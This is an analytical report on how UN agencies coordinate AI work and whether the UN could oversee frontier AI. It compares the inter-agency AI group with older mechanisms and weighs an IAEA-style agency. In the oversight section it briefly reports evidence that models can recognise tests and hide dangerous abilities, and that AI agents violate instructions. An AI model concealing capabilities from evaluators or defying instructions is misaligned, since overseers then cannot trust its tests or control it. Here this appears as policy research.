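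The network recommended a shared UN-wide baseline covering governance, security, responsible use and readiness, with common criteria for judging an AI system before an organisation expands it. This is a promising area for coordination because fifty organisations that each write their own security checklist for the same commercial chatbot are duplicating work, and few of them have reason to defend their own version. In May 2026 the baseline was still a proposal, and members planned a short joint process to define it.

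Members also discussed Mythos, a frontier AI model from Anthropic. In a quick survey, no organisation reported an immediate crisis, but many had briefed senior managers or begun to assess the risks. Many thought their AI and cybersecurity policies only partly covered those risks. The network wanted to protect the UN's own data and systems, so it proposed that agencies share their assessments, work together on security controls and explore safe ways to access frontier models.

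At the same meeting, the network's cybersecurity community asked for guidance on letting a single agency lead its partnerships, because it had trouble formalising one with Mastercard without legal status. UN-Water solves a similar problem by having the UN Office for Project Services manage its money.

The network also planned to ask its members to agree to contribute $10,000 a year each to a shared platform on which agencies could develop and reuse open-source software. If all 23 organisations in the AI survey paid, that would raise $230,000 a year, about a twentieth of UN-Water's planned annual core budget. A regular fee would still improve on UN-Water's reliance on a few donor governments.

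### Several groups for one subject

Besides the IAWG-AI, UN agencies coordinate on AI through a Working Group on Digital Technologies, which is led by ITU and ODET and follows up on the Global Digital Compact. It has five subgroups, including one on AI led by ITU, ODET and UNESCO. According to ITU, this subgroup now holds regular joint meetings with the IAWG-AI.

Another body, the UN Group on the Information Society, has 31 members and 17 observers. ITU is its permanent secretariat, a role the General Assembly reaffirmed in December 2025. ITU describes the group as the UN's mechanism for coherent policy and coordinated programmes "on digital matters". Because AI is a digital matter, the group's field overlaps with that of the IAWG-AI.

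The AI bodies have made a better start than UN-Oceans did at avoiding overlap with other groups, because two of them hold joint meetings and the co-chairs have promised to keep links with the others. The same few agencies lead nearly all of these bodies, which also helps, because an ITU official who chairs one group will probably know what another is doing.

That arrangement gives ITU considerable influence. It co-chairs the IAWG-AI, compiles the list of UN projects, co-leads the AI subgroup and hosts the summit alongside which the first Dialogue met. Its chief information officer became a third co-chair of the Digital and Technology Network's community on generative AI in May 2026. ITU also has its own AI programmes to promote, including more than 470 technical standards published or in development. An agency concerned with labour or human rights could worry that ITU's priorities would come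 first, as Schubert and Gupta worried about UNEP's place in the Environment Management Group. UNESCO's presence as an equal partner should reduce that risk.

Some people outside the UN want governments to look at the UN's coordination of AI work as a whole. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) proposed six outcomes for the Dialogue to pursue over several years, including an "Institutional Coherence Options Paper".

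### AI beside water, energy and the oceans

The table sets the AI group as it stood in 2026 beside the latest known arrangements of the older mechanisms.

| Feature | AI working group | UN-Water | UN-Energy | UN-Oceans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding authority | HLCP in 2020; that mandate ended in 2025 | HLCP in 2003 | HLCP process, 2003–04 | HLCP in 2003; General Assembly terms since 2013 |
| Chair | ITU and UNESCO, below the level of agency head | An agency head | Two co-chairs in 2022 | Participants elect a chair for each meeting |
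| Secretariat | ITU and UNESCO | DESA secretary and a small core staff | DESA | Law of the sea division |
| Budget | None published | About $4.3 million a year planned for 2024–25 | None in its public description | No trust fund |
| Reports to | No body named since October 2025 | HLCP | HLCP | General Assembly, with progress reports to HLCP |
| Outside partners | None; members are UN entities | 52, without a vote | Case by case around 2012 | International Seabed Authority takes part |
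| Link to formal decisions | Named in resolution 79/325 as support for the panel and Dialogue | Leads the water strategy that the Assembly requested | Advice that no process had to consider, as of 2013 | Helps prepare the Secretary-General's ocean reports |

The AI group now has the weakest formal basis of the four. Governments approved the terms of UN-Oceans, and HLCP still receives reports on all three older mechanisms. The AI group instead has a mention by the Assembly, and resolutions or decisions from two ITU conferences and UNESCO's executive board recognising its work. Because the lead agencies' own member states adopted the ITU and UNESCO texts, these could help dissuade either agency from withdrawing its staff, but they do not bind FAO or WHO.

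ITU and UNESCO have led the AI group from the beginning, so its leadership is more stable than UN-Energy's was under a rotating chair. Unlike UN-Water's core team, the two agencies' staff do not depend on a separate trust fund, but their managers there may need them for other work.

In its funding, the AI group is closer to UN-Energy and UN-Oceans than to UN-Water. It may well get more staff time than either, given the size of ITU's AI programme, but nobody outside the two agencies can check this.

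AI companies and civil society organisations have no formal place in the group, though they can take part in the Global Dialogue and AI for Good. That may be enough for exchanging views, but an agency that wants to know what a new AI system can do would often learn more from its developer than from another UN agency. UN-Water, by contrast, allows companies and charities to become partners.

The group's main advantage is its link to formal decisions, because governments, through the Assembly, have asked for its help with a panel and a conference that have fixed dates and an audience. However, neither task requires an agency to change its own AI projects. Of the other two features that Schubert and Gupta proposed, the group has a close link to organisations with a mandate in the field but lacks formal ties with outsiders.

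### No outside evaluation yet

No independent evaluation of the IAWG-AI appears to exist. Nearly everything known about its performance comes from ITU, UNESCO and the CEB. The two lead agencies wrote the final report that HLCP took note of. The commissioned reviews of UN-Water were flawed, but they were more independent than that report. Boston Consulting Group surveyed how UN organisations use AI, but did not examine how well the working group coordinates them.

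The Joint Inspection Unit's programme of work for 2026 includes system-wide reviews of digital transformation and of shared services. Either could look at AI projects, though no review in the programme has AI in its title. Governments could also request an inspection of the AI group, as they did for UN-Oceans, and the Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact would be an obvious time to do so.

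Inspectors would have an early list of AI projects, which was missing for water, energy and the oceans. From the 729 projects reported for 2024, they could pick out those that seemed to do the same job in the same country, then ask the agencies a few years later what had happened to them. If some had merged, the officials involved could explain whether the hub or the working group had contributed.

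## What the record predicts for AI coordination

The table gives forecasts for the IAWG-AI to the end of 2029, based on the history of UN-Water, UN-Energy and UN-Oceans. The General Assembly should have reviewed the Global Digital Compact by then. The percentages are rough judgements.

| Prediction | Confidence | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Inventories, events and joint papers will come more readily than joint programmes for governments | 85% | Ten or more such programmes, each with a shared budget, that the agencies involved credit to the group |
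| Participation will be uneven | 90% | At least 35 of the roughly 50 members lead work, lend staff or pay money in each of two successive years |
| Money for coordination will stay voluntary or in kind | 90% | A regular-budget allocation for coordinating the agencies, or a compulsory fee that most members pay |
| An agency head as chair would raise the group's visibility | 65% | No rise within two years in agency heads' attendance or in AI items on the CEB's agenda |
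| That chair would have no power over duplication | 95% | A member stops or merges a project against its wishes because the chair decided it should |

### Why these predictions

UN-Energy's output was typical of the older mechanisms. According to Schubert and Gupta, its work in 2008 and 2009 included preliminary surveys of members' activities, a report on energy and the Millennium Development Goals, and side events at a food conference and a UN commission. The World Bank and UNDP, which helped lead the cluster that wrote the report, also helped pay for it. A few interested agencies can produce a paper or an event by themselves and finish by a known date, whereas a joint programme ties up money and staff from each agency for years.

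The AI group has already produced principles, a white paper and a list of projects, so half of this prediction has come true. It is not yet clear whether joint programmes will follow. If they do, the reason could be that a donor paid agencies to work together, as the Global Environment Facility did in West Africa, so an evaluator would have to ask the agencies whether the group made any difference.

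Uneven participation is easy to predict in any group of 50. Fewer than half of UN-Energy's members were regularly active, and Zahran and Inomata heard that some UN-Oceans members' activity depended on which official had the job. Fifty-three entities reported AI projects for 2024, but filling in a form takes much less effort than leading a piece of work. It would be more worrying if agencies with plenty of AI work but different concerns from ITU's, such as the International Labour Organization (ILO), stopped attending.

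The prediction about money is based on the record of all three older mechanisms and on the Assembly's wording in 2025. The Assembly might later fund the scientific panel or the Dialogue from the regular budget, but that money would not pay for coordinating the agencies' own projects. If the prediction is wrong, the most likely reason is the $10,000 annual fee that the UN's chief information officers want for a shared software platform. If most members paid it every year, they might accept a similar fee for coordination.

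No agency head chairs the AI group, so predictions about what such a chair would do may never be tested. The prediction that one would raise the group's visibility has one good precedent, UN-Water after 2012, but UN-Water's staff grew over the same period, which may explain some of the gain. AI is also already prominent, so a new chair would add less. It is much more certain that the chair would lack power, because the agencies would keep their separate boards.

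### What AI has in its favour

AI gets far more political attention than the oceans did in 2012, when inspectors met officials who had only recently heard of UN-Oceans. That attention makes it easier to fill a conference, and probably to get a response from an agency head. But the ministers in Geneva in July 2026 were there to discuss AI, and probably few of them cared whether UN agencies were duplicating each other's work, for example by building the same chatbot.

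The group also has two large host agencies, though it is unclear how long they can keep supporting it. ITU's draft budget for 2026 and 2027 makes no provision for cost increases between January 2025 and December 2027, and it lowers estimated staff costs to reflect vacancies and turnover. An ITU manager who is short of staff may want people back from the working group.

The UN General Assembly's request should help the two hosts defend the work to their own member states. But the panel and the Dialogue could both succeed even if every duplicate project continued.

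The best reason to expect more from AI coordination is that the agencies need the same tools and rules for their own operations. FAO and WHO do different jobs in water, but both buy software from some of the same companies and have staff records to protect. Sharing tools and rules can save each of them money without either giving up a programme.

According to the record of the chief information officers' meeting in May 2026, published by the UN Chief Executives Board, a survey on software for managing contacts with partners and donors found strong demand for shared advice and shared ways to connect systems. The record also notes that officials who work on cloud computing proposed buying together to get better terms. The UN Secretariat was trying to depend less on VMware, which organisations use to run their servers, after the supplier Broadcom changed its prices.

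The same network has already taken a minimum standard for making public UN websites accessible to people with disabilities from existing international guidelines, so no agency had to accept a rival's version. The CEB's management committee endorsed the standard, and organisations will report on their digital accessibility through a new indicator. Agencies could agree on common security rules for AI in the same way, and will probably do so well before they set up joint programmes for governments.

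### What may make AI harder

An inventory of AI projects can go out of date faster than one of water projects. An irrigation scheme takes years to plan and build, but an agency could commission and launch a chatbot between two editions of ITU's annual report. By the time another agency saw the chatbot listed there, it might have already signed a contract for a similar one.

AI also attracts donors and publicity, which gives agencies a reason to hold on to their own projects. UN-Oceans had nearly the opposite problem, because agency heads cared too little. There is little direct evidence of rivalry over AI so far, but members refusing to disclose planned projects would be a clear sign of it.

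The budget cuts are easier to document. The UN's 2026 budget of $3.45 billion abolished 2,900 posts, according to IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*, and governments owed $1.586 billion in unpaid dues at the start of December 2025. Across the wider system, the staff cuts of 2025 alone saved over $1 billion, according to FICSA's *ICSC agrees on the changes it will recommend to the General Assembly*. (ICSC is the International Civil Service Commission, which regulates UN pay.)

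Funding cuts at UNAIDS strained relations between its secretariat and its cosponsors, although in principle agencies with less money should be keener to share. Such cuts may well encourage agencies to share software, which saves money quickly, but hurt any joint work that takes officials' time.

UN agencies had much of the expertise on water themselves, but companies have most of the expertise on AI. Even if fifty agencies pool what they know about a new model, they may still know less than its developer. Speakers from Google, Gartner, Boston Consulting Group and Alibaba Cloud advised the chief information officers in May 2026, and the network's cybersecurity group offered training through a Microsoft programme. Participants worried about relying on a narrow set of suppliers.

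The analogy holds best for conflicts between programmes, because each agency still answers to its own board, whatever the subject. It is weakest for software and internal rules, where the older mechanisms had no comparable task. The evidence is also limited. The same committee set up all three mechanisms at about the same time to follow up the same summit, so they are closer to variations on one case than to three independent cases.

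### Who expects better or worse

The High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts appointed by the Secretary-General, named coordination as one of the main gaps in AI governance in its 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. Many UN bodies dealt with some part of AI, but none had a mandate for all of it. The group proposed a small AI office in the UN Secretariat that would connect these efforts and draw on the existing agencies. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which helps support the panel and the Dialogue, now does some of this work.

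The advisory body was right about the coordination gap. Its proposed office would resemble the arrangement UN-Oceans got in 2013, with a permanent place in the Secretariat but no authority over the agencies. Such an office can arrange meetings and keep governments informed, but the record does not justify expecting it to reduce duplication.

Zahran and Inomata were also fairly hopeful. They believed that UN-Oceans had never shown its usefulness because it lacked money, staff and political will, and they wanted to give it the means to try. Their view implies that the AI group, with support from ITU and UNESCO, should produce clearly better results than UN-Oceans did. Schubert and Gupta's analysis implies that the group will still be unable to steer the agencies' work. Both could turn out to be right. Luomi's defence of decentralised energy governance suggests a third view, that some duplication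 is acceptable if it lets agencies try different things. This argument is more persuasive for cheap AI pilots than for wells that draw on the same aquifer.

### The price of a small secretariat

The inspectors proposed a team of two or three professionals and one support worker for UN-Oceans. The calculation below gives the cost of such a team for AI in New York. The inspectors did not specify grades, so the calculation uses one professional post at P-4, a grade for experienced specialists, and the others one grade lower, at P-3.

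Base pay comes from ICSC's *Salary scale for the Professional and higher categories* for 2026. ICSC's post adjustment, which compensates staff for local living costs, adds 75.6% in New York. The employer also pays 15.8% of pensionable pay into the pension fund. Pensionable pay is a separate figure, which ICSC sets at $259,749 for the P-4 post and $218,937 for a P-3.

| Annual cost | P-4 | P-3 |
|---|---|---|
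| Net base pay | $110,360 | $93,858 |
| Post adjustment | $83,432 | $70,957 |
| Employer's pension contribution | $41,040 | $34,592 |
| Total | $234,832 | $199,407 |

These salaries are above the normal steps of each grade, so most people in such posts would earn less. But the totals leave out health insurance, school fees, home leave and recruitment, so the two errors should partly cancel out.

The remaining figures are assumptions: $115,000 for the support worker, $50,000 for travel, translation and a website, and 7% for the host's administration. With three professionals, the secretariat would then cost about $855,000 a year, or $17,100 for each of 50 members. With two, it would cost about $641,000, or $12,800 each. This is close to the range estimated for UN-Oceans from UN-Water's staff budget.

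Geneva would probably cost more. A prudent host would also want a reserve, because staff costs can rise faster than planned. Governments in the Minamata Convention, a treaty on mercury, allowed its secretariat to draw up to $541,749 extra in 2026 and 2027 for this reason.

An equal split is unlikely to last. If only half the members paid, the larger team would cost each of them $34,200. Alternatively, the ten largest members could pay half the total, about $42,800 each. The other forty would then pay about $10,700 each, close to the $10,000 fee planned for the shared software platform.

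Members have rarely paid even this much, though the sums look trivial for a large agency. In 2010, UN-Oceans members gave $60,000 in total for communication work on their online atlas, according to Zahran and Inomata. Split evenly among all fourteen members, that would have been about $4,300 each, a quarter of what each agency would pay for the larger AI team.

Members could also lend the staff. The inspectors pointed to an older committee on ocean science whose member organisations had agreed to try to provide secretariat staff at their own expense. Lending avoids a new fee, but members would still bear the cost, and a member could withdraw its official when money was short.

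### What the staff could do with it

If two of the professionals each examined ten AI projects a week, they could review all 729 projects reported for 2024 in about 37 weeks and identify those that seemed to do the same job in the same country.

If the IAWG-AI found that a farming agency and a development agency were each building an AI tool to advise the same maize growers, it could call both project managers, compare the languages and crops covered, and work out what a single tool would save. It could also draft a joint contract and tell other agencies about it. But nobody at the IAWG-AI appears to have the time to do this for hundreds of projects.

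But if the farming agency wanted to carry on alone, the staff could do little about it. They could not inspect its contracts without permission, delay its spending or make it adopt the other agency's tool.

If a duplicated tool cost $200,000 on average, the larger secretariat would have to prevent five duplicates a year to pay for itself. This may be achievable, since agencies can share software more easily than physical infrastructure such as wells. But given the older mechanisms' record, members would be right to ask for evidence of savings after two or three years.

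### Changes worth making

The evidence is strongest for adding a small dedicated staff, though the comparison of UN-Water with UN-Energy supports this only weakly. The staff should have fixed terms and a written agreement with ITU and UNESCO, so that neither host can quietly give them other work.

The project list should also include planned projects, because an agency that learns of an overlap before it signs a contract can change course cheaply. Each entry needs a budget, a country, a stage and a partner field that accepts "none" as an answer, to avoid the blanks that spoiled the UN-Oceans survey. Some members may resist disclosing plans they are still pitching to donors, but they could list the purpose and country first and add the rest later.

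When the staff find a likely duplicate, both agencies should have to reply in writing within, say, sixty days, and the replies should go to the High-level Committee on Programmes (HLCP) and to the donors. No agency's mandate would change. Joint Inspection Unit recommendations and the shared gender standard already involve similar reporting, but no inter-agency mechanism seems to have used it for individual projects, so the case for it rests on analogy. Donors could make it much more effective by refusing to fund a tool until the applicant has checked the list.

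Common security rules and joint purchasing deserve an early place in the work plan because they benefit members directly. With 50 members, it might also help to work on them in small clusters. Zahran and Inomata suggested clusters for UN-Oceans so that agencies with similar work could meet more often, but they warned that clusters could become isolated from each other. Some members doubted that any reorganisation would matter without staff, and UN-Energy's experience supports that doubt.

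The case for appointing an agency head as chair is weaker. The appointment would cost little and might bring in reluctant members, but the group should have staff first. Companies could advise as partners without a vote, as at UN-Water, as long as they stay out of decisions about products they sell.

### Measuring the effect

An evaluator should record a baseline, which the older mechanisms lacked, before any of these changes begin. The evaluator could draw 60 pairs of similar projects from the list and ask each agency for its plans and budget. Since the staff could not contact every agency at once, they could choose 30 pairs at random for the first year and leave the other 30 for the second.

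After twelve months, the evaluator would count how many pairs in each half had merged, divided up the work or dropped a project. If 9 of the 30 contacted pairs had changed and 3 of the others had, the staff would probably deserve some credit, though with so few pairs chance could still explain the difference. Agencies in the uncontacted half might also hear about the exercise and change their plans early, which would hide part of the effect. This would still be better evidence than any review of the older mechanisms collected.

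The count should separate projects that agencies merged from those that ran out of money, since budget cuts will end many projects. The evaluator should also record how much time members' officials spend on coordination. Inactive members need particular attention, and they may tell the evaluator more in a short telephone call than in another questionnaire.

Agencies also have to agree on what a target means. In May 2026 the chief information officers discussed a 5% target for moving to open-source software. The record of their meeting describes this variously as 5% of the software in use, 5% of the workforce and 5% of the "software stack/budget". An agency could meet the target under one of these definitions and miss it under the other two.

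A body other than ITU and UNESCO should carry out the evaluation, and the Joint Inspection Unit is the obvious candidate. Most of it could be desk work and calls, because expert meetings are expensive. The parties to the Minamata Convention budgeted $96,050 for one meeting of the group that evaluates the treaty's effectiveness, about a ninth of what the larger AI secretariat would cost in a year.

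## What the record says about UN oversight of frontier AI

Even a very good AI working group would only coordinate what UN agencies do. An overseer of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, has to obtain information from the companies that build it and the states where they are based, check that information, and be able to require them to respond.

### What an overseer would need

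If a company's own tests suggested that its new model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, an overseer would need five things. An inter-agency mechanism can supply very little of any of them.

| Requirement | In this example | What an inter-agency mechanism can do |
|---|---|---|
| Information from developers | The company reports the test result before release | Ask for it |
| Technical staff | Specialists in AI testing and in biology | Borrow officials from members or hire a few people |
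| Access for testing | Outsiders repeat the test on the unreleased model | Accept access if the company offers it |
| Authority to inspect | Inspectors examine records the company has not volunteered | Nothing, even with its own members |
| Consequences for refusal | A fine or a ban on release | Publicity at most |

Companies hold most of the information about frontier AI. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the law requires some disclosure, but government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Developers also set their own thresholds for when a model is too risky to release, and nobody outside the companies verifies them.

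Someone who tests a model only by chatting with it may get a false result. The same report describes evidence that some models can recognise a test, which could let them hide a dangerous ability. One remedy is to train a small program to detect dishonesty from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while working out an answer. An outsider needs access to the model's internals to do this, and they are among the most valuable things the company owns.

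Staff would also be hard to find, since few if any UN agencies employ people who test frontier models. According to the Panel, most countries, including many rich ones, also lack that expertise.

National governments come closer to meeting the requirements. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has evaluation agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access before a release. The order rules out compulsory licensing, but the government also put a hold on the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which no UN body could have done.

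### From weak coordination to weak oversight

A pessimist could argue from the history of UN-Water, UN-Energy and UN-Oceans as follows:

1. These mechanisms cannot make their own members change, merge or drop a programme.
2. Overseeing frontier AI means making companies and states do things they would rather not do.
3. A system that cannot direct its own agencies will not be able to direct companies and states, which are more powerful and owe it less.
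4. So the UN is unsuited to overseeing frontier AI.

The inspections and reviews support the first step well. The second step is right in the most important cases, though some companies will cooperate without pressure.

The argument fails at its third step. Governments never gave the mechanisms authority over anyone, so their history shows what coordination achieves without authority. It is weak evidence of what a UN body with authority could do.

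UN-Water, UN-Energy and UN-Oceans also bring together only the agencies' own staff. States can instead create a body by treaty, give it its own mandate, staff and budget, and accept duties towards it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the usual example, and it belongs to all three mechanisms. As a member of UN-Water, it cannot stop an FAO irrigation project, and neither can WHO, because governments have not given members that power. But the IAEA does send inspectors into nuclear plants, because governments agreed to let it.

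### What the atomic energy agency can do

The IAEA began work in 1957 under its own statute. It has a board of 35 governments, around 2,500 staff and a regular budget of more than €400 million a year, roughly a hundred times UN-Water's planned core budget. Member states must contribute to that budget, so the agency does not depend on a few donors to pay its inspectors.

The IAEA's inspections are based on a further treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970. A state without nuclear weapons that joins the treaty must sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The state then declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check its records, take measurements and samples, and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone moves material between visits. If the IAEA's board finds that a state has broken its agreement, it reports the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

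The UN system has provided all five things an overseer needs for at least one dangerous technology, nuclear technology. Private companies run many nuclear plants, just as they build most frontier AI. The IAEA gets access to these plants through the state, which has promised to let inspectors in.

An AI agency that copied the IAEA's rules could end up with strong powers over countries that have little to inspect. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not oblige the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises, including the United States and China, to accept inspections. They have agreed to some voluntarily, at sites they choose. The United States and China also have nearly all the leading AI developers.

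The consequences are also weakest for the most powerful states. The United States and China can each veto a Security Council resolution, so an AI agency that reported refusals to the Council could not expect the Council to act against either of them. Even a much weaker state can resist inspection. North Korea refused an inspection in 1993, expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

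Inspectors can also miss what a state does not declare. Before the 1991 Gulf War they regularly visited Iraq's declared sites, while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme. Governments responded with a protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but each state decides whether to accept it.

AI would probably be harder to account for than uranium. Anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can copy them without producing any physical material to measure. Chips are a better target for tracking. The United Nations report puts 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in the United States and 15% in China, and in several steps of the supply chain a single company has at least 80% of the world market. An agency could start by counting large clusters of chips, but it would still need the owners to explain what the chips were doing.

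Finally, the IAEA took a long time to build. President Eisenhower proposed it in 1953, and the treaty behind most of its inspections came into force 17 years later.

### Would governments give an AI body the same powers?

Governments' past behavior is a better argument for pessimism. They gave UN-Water, UN-Energy and UN-Oceans little money and no authority, even though sharing plans for wells threatened no country's security. Overseeing frontier AI would require far more of both, and governments value the technology much more. They were also wary of UN involvement in energy because energy affected national security. AI now does too, so the states that matter most will probably refuse UN oversight.

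When the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2025, it excluded military AI from both. According to Tanner and colleagues, a US presidential memorandum of June 2026 on AI and national security orders the government to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. A government that will not let its own suppliers restrict its use of AI is unlikely to let an international agency do so.

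But the history of energy supports both sides. Governments kept the UN away from oil and gas, yet they founded a nuclear inspectorate during the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals, but neither wanted many more countries to have the bomb, which made them more willing to support inspections, at least of other countries. The United States and China might likewise come to fear each other's AI, or terrorists' use of AI, more than they dislike inspections.

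The reason governments gave the mechanisms so little support also matters. Some were indifferent, as the inspection of UN-Oceans showed. Indifference can end quickly in a crisis, as it did when governments created UNAIDS during an epidemic, and an AI accident or a frightening test result could have the same effect. Opposition lasts longer, and a government that has considered AI oversight and rejected it may respond to an accident by tightening its own control.

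The record of UN-Water, UN-Energy and UN-Oceans gives good reason to doubt that governments will hand over money and authority without a strong motive, but it includes no case in which they had such a motive and still refused.

The IAEA also offered countries help with nuclear power, medicine and farming in return for giving up nuclear weapons. An AI agency could offer a similar bargain, providing computing power and training to governments that accept common safety rules. This might appeal to the many governments that want help building capacity. But the United States and China need this help least, so the bargain would appeal most to countries with little frontier AI to oversee.

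### The scientific panel's first year

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue are the UN's main governance bodies for AI so far. Neither oversees anyone.

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) asks the Panel's 40 experts to summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. They publish one report a year, with shorter briefs when they see a need, and may brief the Assembly up to twice a year. The report must be relevant to policy but must not recommend policies. Members must disclose conflicts of interest, and none may work for the UN system. The resolution does not require any company or state to answer the Panel's questions.

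The Panel's funding is as precarious as UN-Water's because the Assembly told the Secretary-General to support it within existing resources, so it relies on donations. The United Nations report thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation, and says the Panel could not have done its work without them. It lists 21 people in the secretariat, including three who helped with editing and drafting and two who worked on fundraising and logistics.

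The Panel worked quickly with these means. The Assembly appointed its members in February 2026, they first met in March, and they published a preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. But the report mostly summarised published research, which is much easier to obtain than companies' private test results.

In its report, the Panel found no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and growing evidence of AI agents violating their instructions. It counted over 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to voluntary pledges, but found little evidence of how well they work.

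Tanner and colleagues cite a critique in Tech Policy Press by Tucker, Dignum and others, who argued that the report did not establish its independence. The nine rapporteurs in the secretariat came from UN offices and agencies, including ITU and UNESCO, which have their own AI programmes. However, the three people who helped draft the report answered to the Panel for its content. The Panel's dependence on a few donors may become a bigger problem than its rapporteurs' UN ties, especially if an AI company ever becomes a donor.

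An annual report is also slow for this subject. One study the Panel cites found that the length of the software tasks AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would grow three- to eightfold between annual reports. The shorter briefs could help, if the Panel has the staff to write them. The United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027.

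### What the Global Dialogue agreed on

The Dialogue is a yearly conference of up to two days where governments, companies, researchers and civil society discuss AI governance. It cannot adopt binding rules. Its co-chairs write a summary afterwards.

The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that the first summary found four areas of emerging agreement. AI holds promise for development but also has wide effects on society. Countries need help with computing power, data and skills. Everyone should respect human rights and protect children. No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, so the UN is a "distinctive convening platform".

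Almost any government could sign on to the four areas of agreement, none of which is a prohibition. Some participants had wanted more. IISD reports that Secretary-General António Guterres named red lines as one of four priorities, along with safety, capacity and transparency. Civil society groups asked the co-chairs to include prohibitions on mass biometric surveillance, social scoring and AI that worsens chemical, biological or nuclear threats, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*.

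Governments may have to do more at the second Dialogue, on 3 and 4 May 2027. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page lists the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea as its co-chairs. Under the 2025 resolution, the co-chairs must hold consultations at which governments agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance, which will feed into the Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact. Even an agreement on a common format for reporting serious AI incidents would be more useful than another four general statements.

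### Advocates of an international AI agency

On 21 September 2026, twenty countries, including Germany and Canada, called for a global body to oversee AI. The United States did not join them, and the call resembled a proposal by Anthropic, according to *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* (Hallas, 2026). Two days later, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, were also going to the UN to ask for oversight.

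Support from two leading developers makes the idea more practical, since they would have to supply much of the information. But they have an interest in rules that they helped write and that bind their competitors, so governments would have to keep companies out of decisions about their own models.

Advocates of an agency could learn from the older mechanisms to settle its powers at the start. UN-Water grew for two decades without gaining authority over its members, so an AI body that began as a network with little authority, in the hope that governments would strengthen it later, might well stay that way. The founding treaty should include compulsory contributions, a right to test models and a procedure for refusals. But such a treaty would be much harder to agree on than a network, as Schubert and Gupta's argument about cheap mechanisms implies.

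An agency without the United States and China would also miss most of the developers. Institutions in those two countries produced 94 (about 88%) of the 107 notable AI models that the United Nations report counts for 2025.

Even without them, the twenty countries could agree to admit a frontier model to their markets only if its developer had given test results to an evaluator they trusted. A company would have to decide whether access to those customers justified complying. Refusing the body would then have real consequences, which has not been true of any UN mechanism. But the consequences would apply only to products sold in those countries, so a developer could still use a dangerous model internally.

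### A scientific and convening role

Others want the UN to provide shared evidence and a place to talk, and to leave testing and enforcement to governments. The Panel leans this way, and its report describes a UN platform for regular discussion among developers, governments and scientists as "one promising option", alongside existing summits and standards bodies.

The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed treating the first two Dialogues as one process and using the months between them to find points of agreement and prepare more detailed proposals. It warned against two days of scripted national statements. A speaker at the meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions, like the conductor of an orchestra, without creating new frameworks.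 The comparison slightly overstates the UN's authority, because these institutions don't follow the UN as reliably as players follow a conductor.

The record supports this position most strongly. The older mechanisms were fairly good at producing common statistics, giving shared advice and bringing experts together. If national testing institutes used comparable methods, they could pool their findings about frontier models much as UN-Water's members pool their monitoring data.

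Governments could ignore pooled test results as easily as they can ignore water data. The results would also have a gap that water statistics don't, because much of what matters about a frontier model is a trade secret.

The Panel could make the gap visible without any new power by sending every frontier developer the same short list of questions about dangerous abilities, security and recent incidents. It could then publish the answers and list the unanswered questions. The survey would be small because there are only a handful of such companies. Governments might object that the Panel's mandate covers only existing research, in which case the Assembly could widen it in the 2027 review. The UN-Oceans survey suggests that many answers would be missing, but a list of which companies had refused to answer which questions would still be informative.

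### The United States

The US government opposes giving any international body authority over AI. When the Assembly appointed the Panel in February 2026, US representative Lovelace said the country would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. Inquirer Plus reports that Lovelace also complained about how the UN had chosen the members. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump told the General Assembly in September that the United States totally rejected any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI. Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) reports that Trump said much the same to Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, but added that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

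This position is unusual. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" even with the views of China's leader Xi Jinping. But the United States is home to most of the leading developers, so its refusal matters more than the support of twenty other countries.

The United States has been less opposed to exchanging information. It did not block the resolution that created the Panel and the Dialogue, which the Assembly adopted by consensus, and it sent a White House adviser to speak in Geneva. Members of the older mechanisms similarly described their work at meetings but would not let anyone else change it.

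There is therefore perhaps a 3% chance that a UN body will have a legal right to inspect US developers before the end of 2029. A serious accident or a new president in January 2029 could change the American position, but the treaty would still have to follow. Voluntary sharing of some test results through the UN is much more likely.

### China

China is not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). It is also building its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed an agreement in July 2026 to establish it, and that it will probably be based in Shanghai. Participants in their discussion noted that no Western country and few African ones had joined, and thought it had produced few clear commitments.

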